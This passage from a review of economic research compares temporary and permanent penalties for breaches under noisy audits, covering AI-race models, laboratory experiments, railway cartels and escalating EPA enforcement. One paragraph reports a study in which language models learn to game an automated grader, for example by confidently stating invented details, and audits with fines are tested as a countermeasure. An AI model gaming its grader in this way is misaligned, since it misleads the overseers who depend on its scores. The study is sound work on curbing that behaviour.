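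Suppose a firm's own progress at top speed raises its profit at a rate of 100 percent a year, its rival's progress at top speed lowers it at a rate of 80 percent, and the threshold moves at half of top speed. Suppose also that the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold. If both firms race instead of keeping to a safe pace, each firm's profit grows only 10 percentage points a year faster, because the two effects nearly cancel. But a leader that slows to a safe pace while its rival races gives up 50 percentage points of annual profit growth compared with racing.

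These two figures divide the range of annual disaster risk into three regions. Below 10 percent, the firms cannot keep to pacing, because each would earn more by racing even if the other raced too. Above 50 percent, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would slow down even against a rival that never does. Between 10 and 50 percent, both racing and pacing are equilibria. At a risk of 20 percent and a discount rate of 30 percent, pacing together is worth five times a firm's current annual profit, while racing together is worth 3.3 times. But neither firm can reach the better outcome by slowing down alone.

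Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever after any breach, which is a form of permanent reversion rather than exclusion. This works whenever both firms prefer pacing together to racing together and the risk never exceeds the upper border. Within that limit, perpetual racing is the harshest penalty the firms can credibly threaten, because no equilibrium is worse for either of them.

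A temporary response can also sustain pacing. In the pacing equilibrium, when one firm pulls ahead, its rival races only until it has caught up. Both then pause until safety research catches up with them, unless they have gone so far past the threshold that waiting is no longer worthwhile. With the profits assumed here, this response sustains pacing from the same level of risk as the permanent threat, 10 percent in the example. It also works above 50 percent, where the firms would not carry out a threat to race forever. This model comes closer than any other in this section to comparing temporary and permanent penalties. The result requires that each firm sees a breach immediately and can react before the other has gained much from it.

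### When news arrives late

Developers often use new models internally before anyone outside sees them. When Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their model, pacing becomes harder to sustain. A firm can race in secret and build up a lead that its rival can never close, because once the rival notices and races too, both are at top speed. In the example with a 20 percent risk, their formula implies that even the threat of perpetual racing deters a secret race only if the delay is no longer than about 14 months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

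*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), assumes that stopping is irreversible. Two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop, and the danger ends when both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where further progress would be too risky even for a firm whose rival stood still. A firm is willing to stop first at that point because it knows the other will follow.

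If a firm takes too long to learn that its rival has stopped, there is also an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. In the paper's numerical example, with the rates read as annual, this equilibrium exists when the news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. That limit is very lenient, but the example also assumes a very dangerous technology, with a disaster expected after about a year of racing.

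Faster news that a rival has stopped can also do harm. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that suspect each other of being unwilling ever to stop. Suppose each firm sees only an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing. If the news takes longer than about 2.3 years to arrive, the two can still agree to stop on the same date, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped would be dangerous. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, waiting is safe enough that both prefer it, so neither stops. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a willing rival would follow quickly. A modest improvement in auditing could therefore leave distrustful rivals worse off.

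In both papers, the evidence may arrive late but is never wrong. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) allows for missed breaches but not for false alarms. Its model has any number of players, each of whom can show restraint or defect. If one defects, a public alarm sounds with some probability, and if it sounds, everyone defects forever.

Suppose a developer earns $10 million a quarter when all show restraint and $6 million when all race, that the alarm catches half of breaches, and that δ is 0.95. By Dasdan's condition, the threat of permanent racing deters a gain from breach of up to

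0.95 × 0.5 × 4 / 0.05 = $38 million.

Dasdan proves that no other response to the public evidence is better at sustaining permanent cooperation, as long as a player can always secure at least what it earns when all defect. But if the gain is $12 million, eight quarters of racing would be enough. The extra severity does no harm when there are no false alarms, so this result doesn't show which of the two penalties is better when audits produce false alarms.

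### Models with a regulator

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* studies one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. It covers everyday failures like toxic replies and bad legal advice, not catastrophes. The provider may invest too little in safety because it cannot charge its customers for the full benefit. A legal minimum raises investment but lowers profits. If the minimum is too strict, the provider may leave the market, which has the same effect as excluding it even though it broke no commitment. Because the model assumes perfect enforcement, it cannot show which penalty should enforce the minimum.

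Compliance is also automatic in the model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025). A general-purpose developer builds a model, a specialist adapts it for a particular use, and the two share the revenue. A simple version shows how a safety rule can reduce safety. Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which the two firms split equally, and each firm pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5 units, so the product's safety is 1.

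Suppose the law requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.8. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist must supply all 0.8 units, and it still makes a small profit. The developer's profit rises from 0.75 to 0.8 when it adds nothing, so it stops investing in safety, and the product ends up less safe than without the rule. Laufer and colleagues find that well-chosen minimums for both firms can improve safety and leave both better off. Penalties aimed only at the companies that deploy AI could similarly allow its developers to do less for safety.

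The third model, from *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026), concerns how a regulator gets its evidence. A vendor chooses how easy its system is to audit and how much to spend on preventing harm. Its customer can monitor the system too, but has less reason to do so if switching to another vendor is expensive. The expected penalty depends on the evidence that reaches the regulator. The vendor therefore makes its system only as auditable as buyers require, and then prevents less harm than would be best for society.

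In the paper's worked example, the chance of harm is 60 percent if the vendor does nothing. With high switching costs and no independent audits, the vendor lowers it to 37 percent. Easier switching brings the chance down to 27 percent, and adding strong independent audits brings it to zero. By the paper's formula, a penalty about 3.3 times as large would also bring it to zero without those audits, but it may be impossible to increase the penalty that much for a developer with limited assets. The model doesn't include exclusion, but the threat of exclusion would depend on the same evidence as the penalty.

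### How much a developer gains by racing

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses illustrative numbers to model the temptation. Three labs each decide how much of their computing power to use for making their models more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. Its chance is 55 percent with a year's lead over two level rivals, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three.

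When the labs race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend this period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 percent. Under that rule, the labs accept another month of delay if it lowers the total hazard by 0.25 percent, whereas a racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3 percent, mostly because the delay would reduce its chance of winning the prize.

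These figures describe a scenario. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that the labs race at an assumed speed. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, the reduction a racing lab demands falls to 1.7 percent, still about seven times what the common rule requires.

On the baseline figures, a lab would gain a lot by breaking the common rule. Suppose two labs kept to it and the third spent 5 percent of its computing power on capability research instead of the permitted 0.06 percent. The third lab would finish in about 33 months and have an 88 percent chance of winning the prize. Its expected payoff would rise by about 70 percent, even after allowing for the greater risk of catastrophe. An agreement that requires safety audits but does not limit speed, such as the White House accord,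 does nothing to reduce this incentive.

The model has no penalties, but it suggests that excluding one of three racing labs could have the side effect of slowing the other two. Three labs would spend 50 percent of their computing power on capability research, and the risk would be 75 percent. With two labs, those figures would be 11 percent and 53 percent. A fine would leave all three in the race.

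### A prize that ends the race

In Gan's model, the labs earn nothing until the end. None of the seven papers shows how a prize that comes only at the end affects the choice of penalty, so the argument here extends the earlier model of one developer and a regulator.

Suppose winning the race would put a developer beyond the regulator's reach, for example because it became too important or too powerful to punish. A 50 percent chance of winning before a penalty takes effect would then halve the deterrent force of every penalty, including exclusion. With the earlier figures and the value of the developer's business unchanged, the largest gain from breach that exclusion can deter falls from $43.8 million to $21.9 million. If the developer is nearly certain to win before a penalty takes effect, the penalty would barely deter it.

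But a developer excluded before the race ends also loses its chance at the prize. Suppose three developers compete for a $1 billion prize in a one-year race. Each has a one-in-three chance of winning if all comply, and skipping safety tests raises a developer's own chance to one in two. The regulator audits once, at the start of the year, and the audit again catches half of breaches and flags 5 percent of compliant developers. The table shows the expected prize minus expected losses from the penalty, in millions of dollars. The calculation leaves out discounting and uses the earlier section's figures for losses to the developer's ordinary business.

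| Penalty after a flag | If it complies | If it breaches | Deters the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 333 | 500 | No |
| Fine of 28.1 | 332 | 486 | No |
| Exclusion after the finish, prize kept | 328 | 449 | No |
| Suspension until the finish | 315 | 234 | Yes |
| Exclusion before the finish | 312 | 199 | Yes |

In the stationary model, the fine and the four-quarter suspension were nearly equivalent. In the race model, only the suspension deters the breach, because the suspended developer misses the end of the race. When the prize is decisive, the timing of a penalty matters more than whether it is permanent. A suspension that lasts until the race ends deters almost as well as exclusion, but exclusion that begins after the race does not deter the breach.

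A much larger fine could still deter the breach if the winner remained subject to the law. The regulator could fine only the winner, if the audit had flagged it, and $714 million would be just enough. Collecting that fine is plausible if the prize is a profitable lead in the market, but much less so if the prize is enough power to ignore a court.

If skipping the tests made a developer certain to win, the threat of exclusion before the finish would deter it only if the audit caught at least 62 percent of breaches. The regulator would also have to act in time. In Gan's scenario, racing labs take about 15 months to cover the first half of the distance and only three to cover the second, so a quarterly audit might take place only once during the most dangerous period. An appeal could easily last longer than three months.

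False alarms also become more harmful, because a suspended developer would return to a race that someone else had already won. In the table, false alarms cost a compliant developer an average of $18 million under suspension and $22 million under exclusion, so making the penalty temporary saves it only $4 million. Readmission after a more thorough audit, as suggested in the previous section, would reduce this harm if the audit came quickly enough.

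## Laboratory experiments on noisy evidence, fines and expulsion

The theory so far assumes that players work out the best punishment and carry it out. Experimenters can test whether people do this, because they control the payoffs, the noise and the chance that the game continues. Most of their subjects are students playing for small sums, so the results are a better guide to how behaviour shifts when evidence or penalties change than to how often a company would breach its commitments.

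### Cooperation as the signal gets worse

Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, tested the theory of noisy public evidence on 240 students at Ohio State University. Subjects played in pairs, each choosing low or high output. Each earned 25 points if both chose low and 16 if both chose high. If only one chose high, that subject earned 28 and the other earned 15. After each round, the game had a 90 percent chance of continuing, which corresponds to δ = 0.9.

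Subjects saw a number that averaged 20 if both cooperated, 18 if one cheated and 16 if both cheated. Four treatments added different amounts of noise to this number. In a fifth, subjects changed partners every round, and in a sixth, they didn't see the number. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation (the 9 points between 16 and 25) subjects achieved once they had some experience.

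| Treatment | Standard deviation of noise | Most that theory allows | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 100% | 84.5% |
| Low noise | 1.4 | 94.8% | 77.4% |
| Medium noise | 5.7 | 48.6% | 69.5% |
| High noise | 14.1 | 0% | 46.7% |
| New partner every round | none | 0% | 41.8% |
| No signal | no signal | 0% | 27.0% |

Cooperation fell with each increase in noise, as the theory predicts, and with high noise it was not significantly higher than among strangers. Payoffs fit the theory less well, since subjects earned less than in the best equilibrium when the signal was accurate and much more when it was noisy. Aoyagi and Fréchette suggest that mistakes explain part of this, because a mistake lowers payoffs when players mostly cooperate and raises them when players mostly don't. The experimenters had also chosen payoffs that encourage cooperation.

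Over a session, cooperation rose in the treatments where players could in theory sustain it and fell in the others. A company with years of experience and paid analysts would probably end up closer to the theoretical prediction than students did in an hour.

### Slow to punish

In the best equilibrium of this game, players stop cooperating forever, but only after a very low signal. With low noise, the trigger is about 15.6, and the signal falls below that in only 0.6 percent of rounds if both players cooperate. Aoyagi and Fréchette's estimates imply a similar trigger, about 15.4, for a subject who always opened by cooperating, although subjects reacted more gradually than a sharp trigger implies. They also forgave much faster. In most treatments, the best-fitting strategy depended only on the latest signal and resumed cooperation as soon as the signal recovered. Permanent punishment and punishment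 that always lasted one round both fitted poorly.

The game cannot test Abreu's short, harsh "stick-and-carrot" penalty, because neither player can do anything worse than stop cooperating. Mason and Phillips (2002) came closer to testing it, with two firms that chose outputs and could see each other's choices. According to Aoyagi and Fréchette, the subjects' behaviour was more consistent with long, mild punishment than with Abreu's penalty. So people don't seem to arrive at his penalty by themselves. This is a bigger problem for rivals policing each other than for a legislature, which can write such a penalty into law.

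Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied how people respond to evidence that may be wrong. Their 384 subjects played in pairs at a Harvard laboratory, and after each round the game continued with probability 7/8. A subject who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner received 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment. In the main treatments, the computer reversed one choice in eight, and subjects could not tell whether a partner's uncooperative move was deliberate.

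Subjects cooperated 49 to 61 percent of the time where an equilibrium could support cooperation, and 32 percent of the time where none could. After a partner's first bad move, they cooperated 63 to 77 percent of the time in the treatments with cooperative equilibria, compared with 13 to 42 percent in similar games without errors. When the benefit of cooperation was 8 points, about 57 percent of subjects punished only after two or three bad moves, 14 percent punished the first, 23 percent never cooperated and 6 percent always did.

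Waiting before punishing makes sense with this much noise. A partner who always tries to cooperate appears to cheat in one round in eight, and in both of two consecutive rounds only one time in 64. But a player who alternates between cooperating and cheating may never be punished. Fudenberg and colleagues looked for subjects who did this and found no significant number. Where cooperation was an equilibrium, the lenient strategies were among the most successful.

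Some lenient subjects were unforgiving. When the benefit was 4 points, an estimated 53 percent of subjects used strategies that never return to cooperation once punishment starts, and most of these subjects started punishing only after two or three bad rounds. That figure may be too high, because the games averaged only eight rounds and the estimates cannot distinguish permanent punishment from punishment lasting three rounds or more.

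FORRT's atlas of replications reports, in its entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, that a later project successfully repeated the experiment. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) also found more lenient strategies when evidence was noisy. *Repeated partnerships with multiple equilibria and imperfect monitoring* (Kloosterman, 2020) found that subjects in partnerships of known length gave up for good after enough failed projects. Many people therefore tolerate one piece of bad evidence but respond severely to several, much like a regulator that waits for a second flag before stopping a developer.

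Subjects may forgive because they doubt the evidence, or because punishing hurts them too, which was the basis of Farrell and Maskin's objection. To separate these motives, an experiment needs a game in which the most efficient agreement differs from the one players would not want to renegotiate. Embrey, Frechette and Stacchetti (2016) made this comparison in *An Experimental Study of Imperfect Public Monitoring*.

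*It's the thought that counts* (2015) studied games in which subjects could see what a partner had intended as well as what happened. When cooperation brought low returns, some subjects punished their partners even for what they could see were accidents.

### Severity when records can be wrong

In the games above, subjects could punish only by withdrawing cooperation. In *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, Ambrus and Greiner (2011) let subjects impose a separate penalty on a particular person. The 339 subjects, at the University of New South Wales, played 50 rounds in fixed groups of three. Each round, a subject received 20 tokens and either kept them or contributed them all to the group. A contribution gave each member, including the contributor, 10 tokens.

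In half of the treatments, the public record was accurate. In the rest, it listed a contributor as a non-contributor 10 percent of the time but never the reverse, like an audit that raises false alarms but misses no breaches. Some groups had no way to punish. In others, a member could spend a token to take 3 tokens from someone else (moderate punishment) or 6 (severe punishment).

The next table compares groups that could punish with groups that could not. It splits the change in earnings into two parts, in tokens per person per round, using the averages that Ambrus and Greiner report.

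| Public record | Punishment | Gain from extra contributions | Lost to punishment | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Moderate | 3.40 | 2.54 | +0.86 |
| Accurate | Severe | 6.01 | 3.36 | +2.65 |
| 10% false alarms | Moderate | 2.78 | 5.70 | −2.92 |
| 10% false alarms | Severe | 6.00 | 4.54 | +1.46 |

When records could be wrong, moderate punishment left people worse off than no punishment, though the difference was significant in only some of the statistical tests. Severe punishment left them about as well off as no punishment, with a gain of 1.46 that could be due to chance.

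The moderate penalty was too small to reliably deter subjects from keeping the tokens. Keeping them gained a subject 10 tokens but increased that subject's punishment by an average of about 4.9 tokens under the moderate version and 7.6 under the severe one. Both amounts are smaller than the gain, but a subject who kept the tokens also risked losing the others' future contributions. Subjects contributed in 80 percent of rounds under severe punishment but only 48 percent under moderate punishment, so members under moderate punishment went on paying to punish one another for the whole game.

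Wrongful punishment accounts for less of the loss than one might expect. Assuming members treated true and false bad records alike, people lost about 0.4 tokens per round because of false records under moderate punishment and 0.9 under severe. Contributors with accurate records lost another 0.7 and 1.3, perhaps because of spite or old grudges. The severe penalty did twice as much harm to contributors as the moderate one, but it more than doubled the gain from cooperation.

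False records also did indirect harm. Punished contributors were less likely to contribute in the next round, even when their record had been wrong, although the effect was smaller in that case.

This form of punishment resembles a suspension more than a fine, because nobody received the tokens taken from the punished member. If those tokens had gone into a common fund and nobody had behaved differently, the group would have lost only what the punishers spent. With false alarms, moderate punishment would then have raised earnings by 1.3 tokens and severe punishment by 5.4. A regulator that collects fines avoids most of this loss, but the experiment still supports the earlier conclusion that a penalty too small to deter is not worth imposing.

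### Expulsion from a group

Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005), in *Cooperation under the Threat of Expulsion in a Public Goods Experiment*, let a majority of a group vote to move a member to a poorer group for the rest of the session. Contributions rose to nearly everything the subjects had, mostly because of the threat of expulsion rather than actual expulsions. The groups also earned more than similar groups without the vote.

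This is good evidence that exclusion deters, but the members saw one another's contributions without error. At the 10 percent false-alarm rate in Ambrus and Greiner's experiment, a person who always contributed would have had only a 21 percent chance of lasting 15 rounds if the first bad record led to expulsion. Human voters might well have been more lenient, as the subjects in the noisy two-player games were. The group also had no option to impose an equally severe fine, so the experiment can't show whether the permanence of expulsion added to its deterrent effect.

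### Small fines and rare fines

The best-known evidence that a fine can backfire comes from a field experiment. Gneezy and Rustichini observed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks (*A Fine Is a Price*, 2000). From the fifth week, six of the centres fined parents 10 shekels, less than $3, for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. Lateness at these centres roughly doubled and stayed high after they dropped the fine.

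The fine may have worked as a price in Cooter's sense, so parents felt entitled to buy extra time. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents inferred from the small fine that nothing worse would follow. Before the fine, they didn't know how a centre would treat someone who was always late, and it might have refused to keep the child. Similarly, a low statutory fine could make a developer less worried about losing its licence.

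The experiment covered only ten centres in one city, so a few unusual centres could have affected the result. It also tested one small fine, so it doesn't show that a fine larger than the gain from a breach would backfire. A fine may also displace less guilt at a company that already calculates the cost of a breach than in a parent who is keeping a teacher waiting.

*Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Friesen, 2012) reports a laboratory experiment in which raising the fine deterred more than an equivalent rise in the chance of punishment. Risk aversion would produce this result. The result supports Becker's case for rare, heavy penalties, but Friesen notes that empirical studies of crime tend to find the reverse. The comparison covers only deterrence, not the harm from wrongful penalties.

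### An AI race with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people act as rival developers. Their main analysis covers 338 participants, who played in pairs. Each round, a participant chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

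The participant in front won a prize of 100 points, or both shared it if they tied. But a winner could lose everything, and the probability of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the treatment. For a race of average length (nine rounds), the payoffs imply the following expected earnings for participants who always make the same choice.

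| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At the two higher risks, a player earns more by matching the rival's choice, whether that is Safe or Unsafe. Fudenberg and Koh found the same pattern in the middle range of their model, where racing and pacing are both equilibria.

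Before collecting their data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play Safe more often at higher risk. They found no difference between the 60 and 90 percent treatments, and participants' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. In analyses they had not planned in advance, the rival's last move mattered most. If a participant was level in the race and had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival raised the participant's odds of playing Unsafe by more than 80 percent. Participants who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was weaker.

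In this game, the loss represented an accident and only winners could incur it, so a participant who was certain to lose risked nothing by playing Unsafe. A regulator that punished only winners would create similar incentives. To deter a developer that is falling behind, a penalty has to apply wherever the developer finishes. The experiment also suggests that increasing an already severe penalty may achieve little if developers expect their rivals to breach. That interpretation rests partly on unplanned analyses and needs a new experiment designed to test it.

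Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same race to language models through seven model services and added versions with three to five players. They tested whether the models understood the game before interpreting their choices. Models could recall the rules well and still lose track of the state of the race or miscalculate the expected payoff. Rewording the task without changing its rules could also change their choices. Models that played Unsafe about equally often sometimes responded very differently to a rival's moves or to being behind. Researchers therefore can't use language models as substitutes for human participants, let alone for companies.

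### Fines in model training

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), Wang, Du and colleagues compared the effects of the certainty and severity of punishment on language models during training. Developers often train a model with an automated grader, and the model learns to score higher partly by giving better answers and partly through tricks, such as confidently stating invented details. Wang and colleagues audited a random share of answers with better graders. An audited answer received the better graders' score, minus a fine if the original score had been too high.

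One experiment compared three combinations of fine rate and audit frequency with the same expected fine. The fine rate was 50 with 2 percent of answers audited, 20 with 5 percent and 5 with 20 percent. Each combination ran three times. Independent AI judges then compared the trained model's answers with those it gave before this training. They preferred the trained model's answers in 66.6 percent of comparisons with no audits, 67.2 percent with rare, severe fines and 71.4 percent with frequent, mild ones. Frequent audits also gave the model more accurate scores to learn from, but auditing 5 percent of answers without any fine raised the preference rate only to 68.0 percent.

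Frequent, mild fines did better in this comparison than rare, severe ones, but they required ten times as many audits, an expense Becker wanted to avoid.

The result concerns models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, not companies, and Wang and colleagues make no claim about real regulators. Part of their explanation wouldn't carry over to a company. Training adjusts a model in response to the scores its answers receive, so a few very large fines distort the adjustments, and a fine that is never imposed has no effect. A company, by contrast, can read the law and change its plans before anyone has paid a fine.

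## Field evidence from cartels, polluters and excluded firms

Real firms risk far more money than laboratory subjects do, but nobody assigns their penalties at random. Firms that lose access to a market tend to be smaller than firms that are only fined, or to have done something worse, so we can learn little about the penalties by comparing how the two groups behave afterwards. The better studies follow the same firms as the penalties they face change.

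### Price wars on the railways

In the 1880s, the railways that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast ran a cartel called the Joint Executive Committee. It operated openly because the United States had not yet outlawed cartels. The committee set official freight rates and allotted each of its three to five members a share of the traffic. Its consultant, Albert Fink, collected figures on every railway's shipments out of Chicago, but a member could still offer its customers secret discounts. The railways also competed with ships on the Great Lakes, except in winter, when the lakes froze.

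*A Study of Cartel Stability* (Porter, 1983) used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether the cartel switched between cooperation and price wars, as in Green and Porter's model. A low freight rate could reflect weak demand instead of a price war, so Porter estimated two equations together. One models how much grain the railways carried, given the rate and whether the lakes were open to shipping. The other models the rate, given the tonnage, the season and whether the cartel was cooperating. Open lakes reduce demand for rail transport without changing the cost of running a train, which helps to separate the two relationships.

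Porter dated the wars in two ways. He first used press reports, then treated cooperation as unobserved and used a statistical model to sort the weeks into a high-rate and a low-rate regime. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, repeated the exercise and counted the weeks of stability in each year. The remaining weeks were weeks of war.

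| Year | Weeks in the data | War weeks according to the press | War weeks estimated from rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| 1881 | 52 | 37 | 26 |
| 1882 | 52 | 4 | 11 |
| 1883 | 52 | 5 | 0 |
| 1884 | 52 | 30 | 19 |
| 1885 | 52 | 40 | 26 |
| 1886 | 16 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 328 | 125 | 82 |

The cartel thus spent between a quarter and well over a third of its time in price wars. Mariuzzo and Walsh's estimates imply that, for the same tonnage, rates were 44 percent higher in cooperative weeks than in price-war weeks if the press dated the wars correctly, and 87 percent higher with the estimated dates. The 87 percent figure is probably too high, because the estimated dates are themselves based on when rates were low.

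The annual totals don't show how long each war lasted. Mariuzzo and Walsh estimate that about 79 percent of any change in the cartel's stability carried over to the following week. In a simple model with that persistence, wars would last about six weeks on average, with about 20 weeks of cooperation between them. The real wars may have been longer, because the estimate controls for other influences, such as the opening of the lakes.

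The railways had two distinct pricing regimes, and they returned to cooperation after each price war. Both findings fit the theory of finite punishment. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, re-estimated the model with explicit probabilities of moving from one regime to the other, and found that the weeks of price war came in unbroken runs.

The causes of the price wars fit the theory less well. In the theory, a war should follow evidence that somebody may have cheated. Ellison tested several kinds of suspicious evidence and found that wars were more likely after one railway had carried an unusually large share of the grain, and after demand had been unexpectedly low, though both effects were only marginally significant. In his lecture slides *Dynamic Competition* (2022), he adds that these triggers were too weak to deter cheating, because a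 secret discount brought in more money than the railway stood to lose from the slightly higher risk of a war.

Ellison also found signs that some railways gave secret discounts, although no firm does so in Green and Porter's equilibrium. Perhaps the cartel was badly designed, the dates of the price wars are wrong, or Ellison missed a stronger trigger.

Mariuzzo and Walsh point to a different trigger. They compared grain prices in New York with what traders had expected a week earlier, and found that the cartel became less stable after an unexpected rise. A typical surprise raised the chance of instability by about 3 percentage points the next week and 15 points in the long run, while unusual market shares had no significant effect. They explain that each railway saw a boom but no gain in its own profits, and could not tell whether its rivals had taken the traffic. This is a plausible source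 of suspicion, but in Green and Porter's model a price war starts when demand collapses.

*The JEC Revisited* offers a rival explanation that does not involve suspicion. It argues that heavy debts made the railways less able to sustain a cartel. The express-delivery companies of the period were all creditors, and their cartel had no breakdowns. Two cartels are too few to settle the matter, but the argument is relevant to AI developers that borrow heavily. If a firm may go bankrupt, part of any future loss falls on its lenders, so the threat of that loss deters its owners less.

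The railways' history shows that rivals can repeatedly punish one another for a while and then resume cooperation, but not that the punishment prevented much cheating. Fink's shipment data didn't prevent long price wars either, perhaps because a railway's share of the traffic was only indirect evidence of the rates it charged.

### Escalating penalties for polluters

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and its state counterparts treat an industrial plant more harshly if it has a bad record, much as in Harrington's model of leverage. They class a plant that violates the Clean Air Act as a "regular violator". If the violation is serious, or if the plant keeps offending, they can designate it a "high-priority violator", which brings more inspections, higher fines and deadlines for repairs. To leave this status, the plant must resolve all its outstanding violations, including minor ones.

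*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) studies what this escalation achieves and describes a Texas oil refinery. In 2011, workers there closed a valve that should have stayed open, causing a leak of benzene and other chemicals, and the refinery became a high-priority violator. The next year it had a minor release, similar to several earlier ones, and its new status doubled the fine. It returned to ordinary treatment in 2013, after investing twice in pollution control and monitoring.

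The data cover about 108,000 plants from 2007 to 2013. About 88 percent were always in compliance, and only 4 percent were ever high-priority violators. The table gives averages per quarter from Blundell and colleagues.

| | In compliance | Regular violator | High-priority violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
| Average fine, including plants that paid nothing | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |
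| Chance of a new violation | 0.3% | 3.2% | 9.3% |
| Chance that the plant invests in pollution control | not counted | 4.9% | 17.5% |

High-priority violators invest more often, but they also have worse problems to fix, so the table can't show that the status caused the investment. Blundell and colleagues therefore built a model in which each plant weighs the cost of investing against the penalties it expects if it doesn't. They looked for the costs that best explain when plants invested. For example, if plants in one region invest only when they face very large future fines, investment there must be expensive relative to fines.

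If all plants have the same costs, the status is as unwelcome to a plant as a fine of $10,900 a quarter, on top of the actual fines and inspections. This extra burden may reflect damage to the plant's reputation and its relations with neighbours. An investment is as costly as a fine of about $480,000.

These figures help explain how a modest penalty can lead to a large investment. Together, the status and the average fine cost a high-priority violator about $19,000 a quarter. For a plant that never fixed its problems, the total would be worth about $1.5 million today at the study's discount rate, roughly three times the cost of investing. The penalty lasts until the plant fixes its problems, so the agency doesn't need to set its length in advance. A suspension that ends when a developer passes a thorough audit works the same way.

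However, only 49 percent of high-priority violators returned to compliance in the quarter after investing, while 26 percent became regular violators and 25 percent remained high-priority violators.

In their preferred model, Blundell and colleagues let costs differ between plants. For the largest group, 44 percent of plants, the status is equivalent to a fine of $5,600 a quarter. For another 17 percent it is equivalent to $38,500, and for about 2 percent, $323,900. A regulator that cannot observe these differences can start with a light penalty, which persuades plants to fix their problems if they can do so cheaply, and reserve heavy penalties for the rest.

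All these amounts are in dollars of fines, and a fine may cost a plant more than its face value. Blundell and colleagues compared their estimates with survey data on the cost of pollution equipment and concluded that a dollar of fines costs a plant at least $2.40 once legal work and damage to its reputation are included.

They then used the model to simulate enforcement without escalation. In this simulation, all violators in the same industry, region and risk category face the same fines, and high-priority status itself adds no burden. The table compares this system with the existing one and with one that doubles the fines for high-priority violators. Amounts are averages per plant per quarter.

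| Policy | High-priority violators | Fines | Damage from pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing escalation | 1.4% | $320 | $1.53 million |
| No escalation, same total fines | 30.8% | $320 | $4.04 million |
| No escalation, same pollution | 2.8% | $1,980 | $1.53 million |
| High-priority fines doubled | 1.0% | $360 | $1.48 million |

If the EPA collected the same amount in fines without escalation, pollution damage would rise by 164 percent. To keep pollution at its existing level, the agency would have to collect more than six times as much. But legal caps and bankruptcy law limit how far it can raise fines, and Blundell and colleagues note that driving plants out of business over small infractions would undermine political support for the agency.

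Doubling the highest fines would cut damage by only about 3 percent. Once the heaviest penalty is large enough to make most plants fix their problems, raising it further achieves little.

The 164 percent figure is much less certain than it looks. The $4.04 million estimate has a standard error of $1.19 million and depends on how much plants' costs differ. In a 2019 version of the paper, a model that gave all plants the same costs predicted a rise in damage of only about 21 percent. When costs vary, some plants find investment so expensive compared with a flat fine that they stay in violation for very long periods and pollute heavily. Blundell and colleagues show that the varied-cost model fits plants' repeated investments much better, which is a good reason to prefer it.

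The simulation has other limits. It holds the inspection policy fixed, measures pollution only roughly, misses small improvements in how plants operate, and assumes that plants correctly foresee what the regulator will do. It also leaves out the threat of closure, so it can't show whether escalating fines deter as well as exclusion would.

Studies of policy changes rely less on modelling assumptions. The EPA kept a watch list of high-priority violators that had not resolved their violations in time, and the names on some of the lists became public from late 2011. Evans found in *The Clean Air Act Watch List* (2016) that a plant's first listing reduced its probability of a violation by 10 to 15 percentage points. A quasi-experimental study by Blundell compared manufacturing plants with similar ones in nearby southern states. It also found that enforcement works, and that plants may respond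 to future penalties as well as current ones.

In 2014 the EPA narrowed its criteria for high-priority status. Salimgarieva and Blundell (2025) found that emissions then fell more in the states most affected by the revision. This may be because inspectors could concentrate on the most harmful plants. If so, a regulator can make its heaviest finite penalty more effective by using it on fewer offenders.

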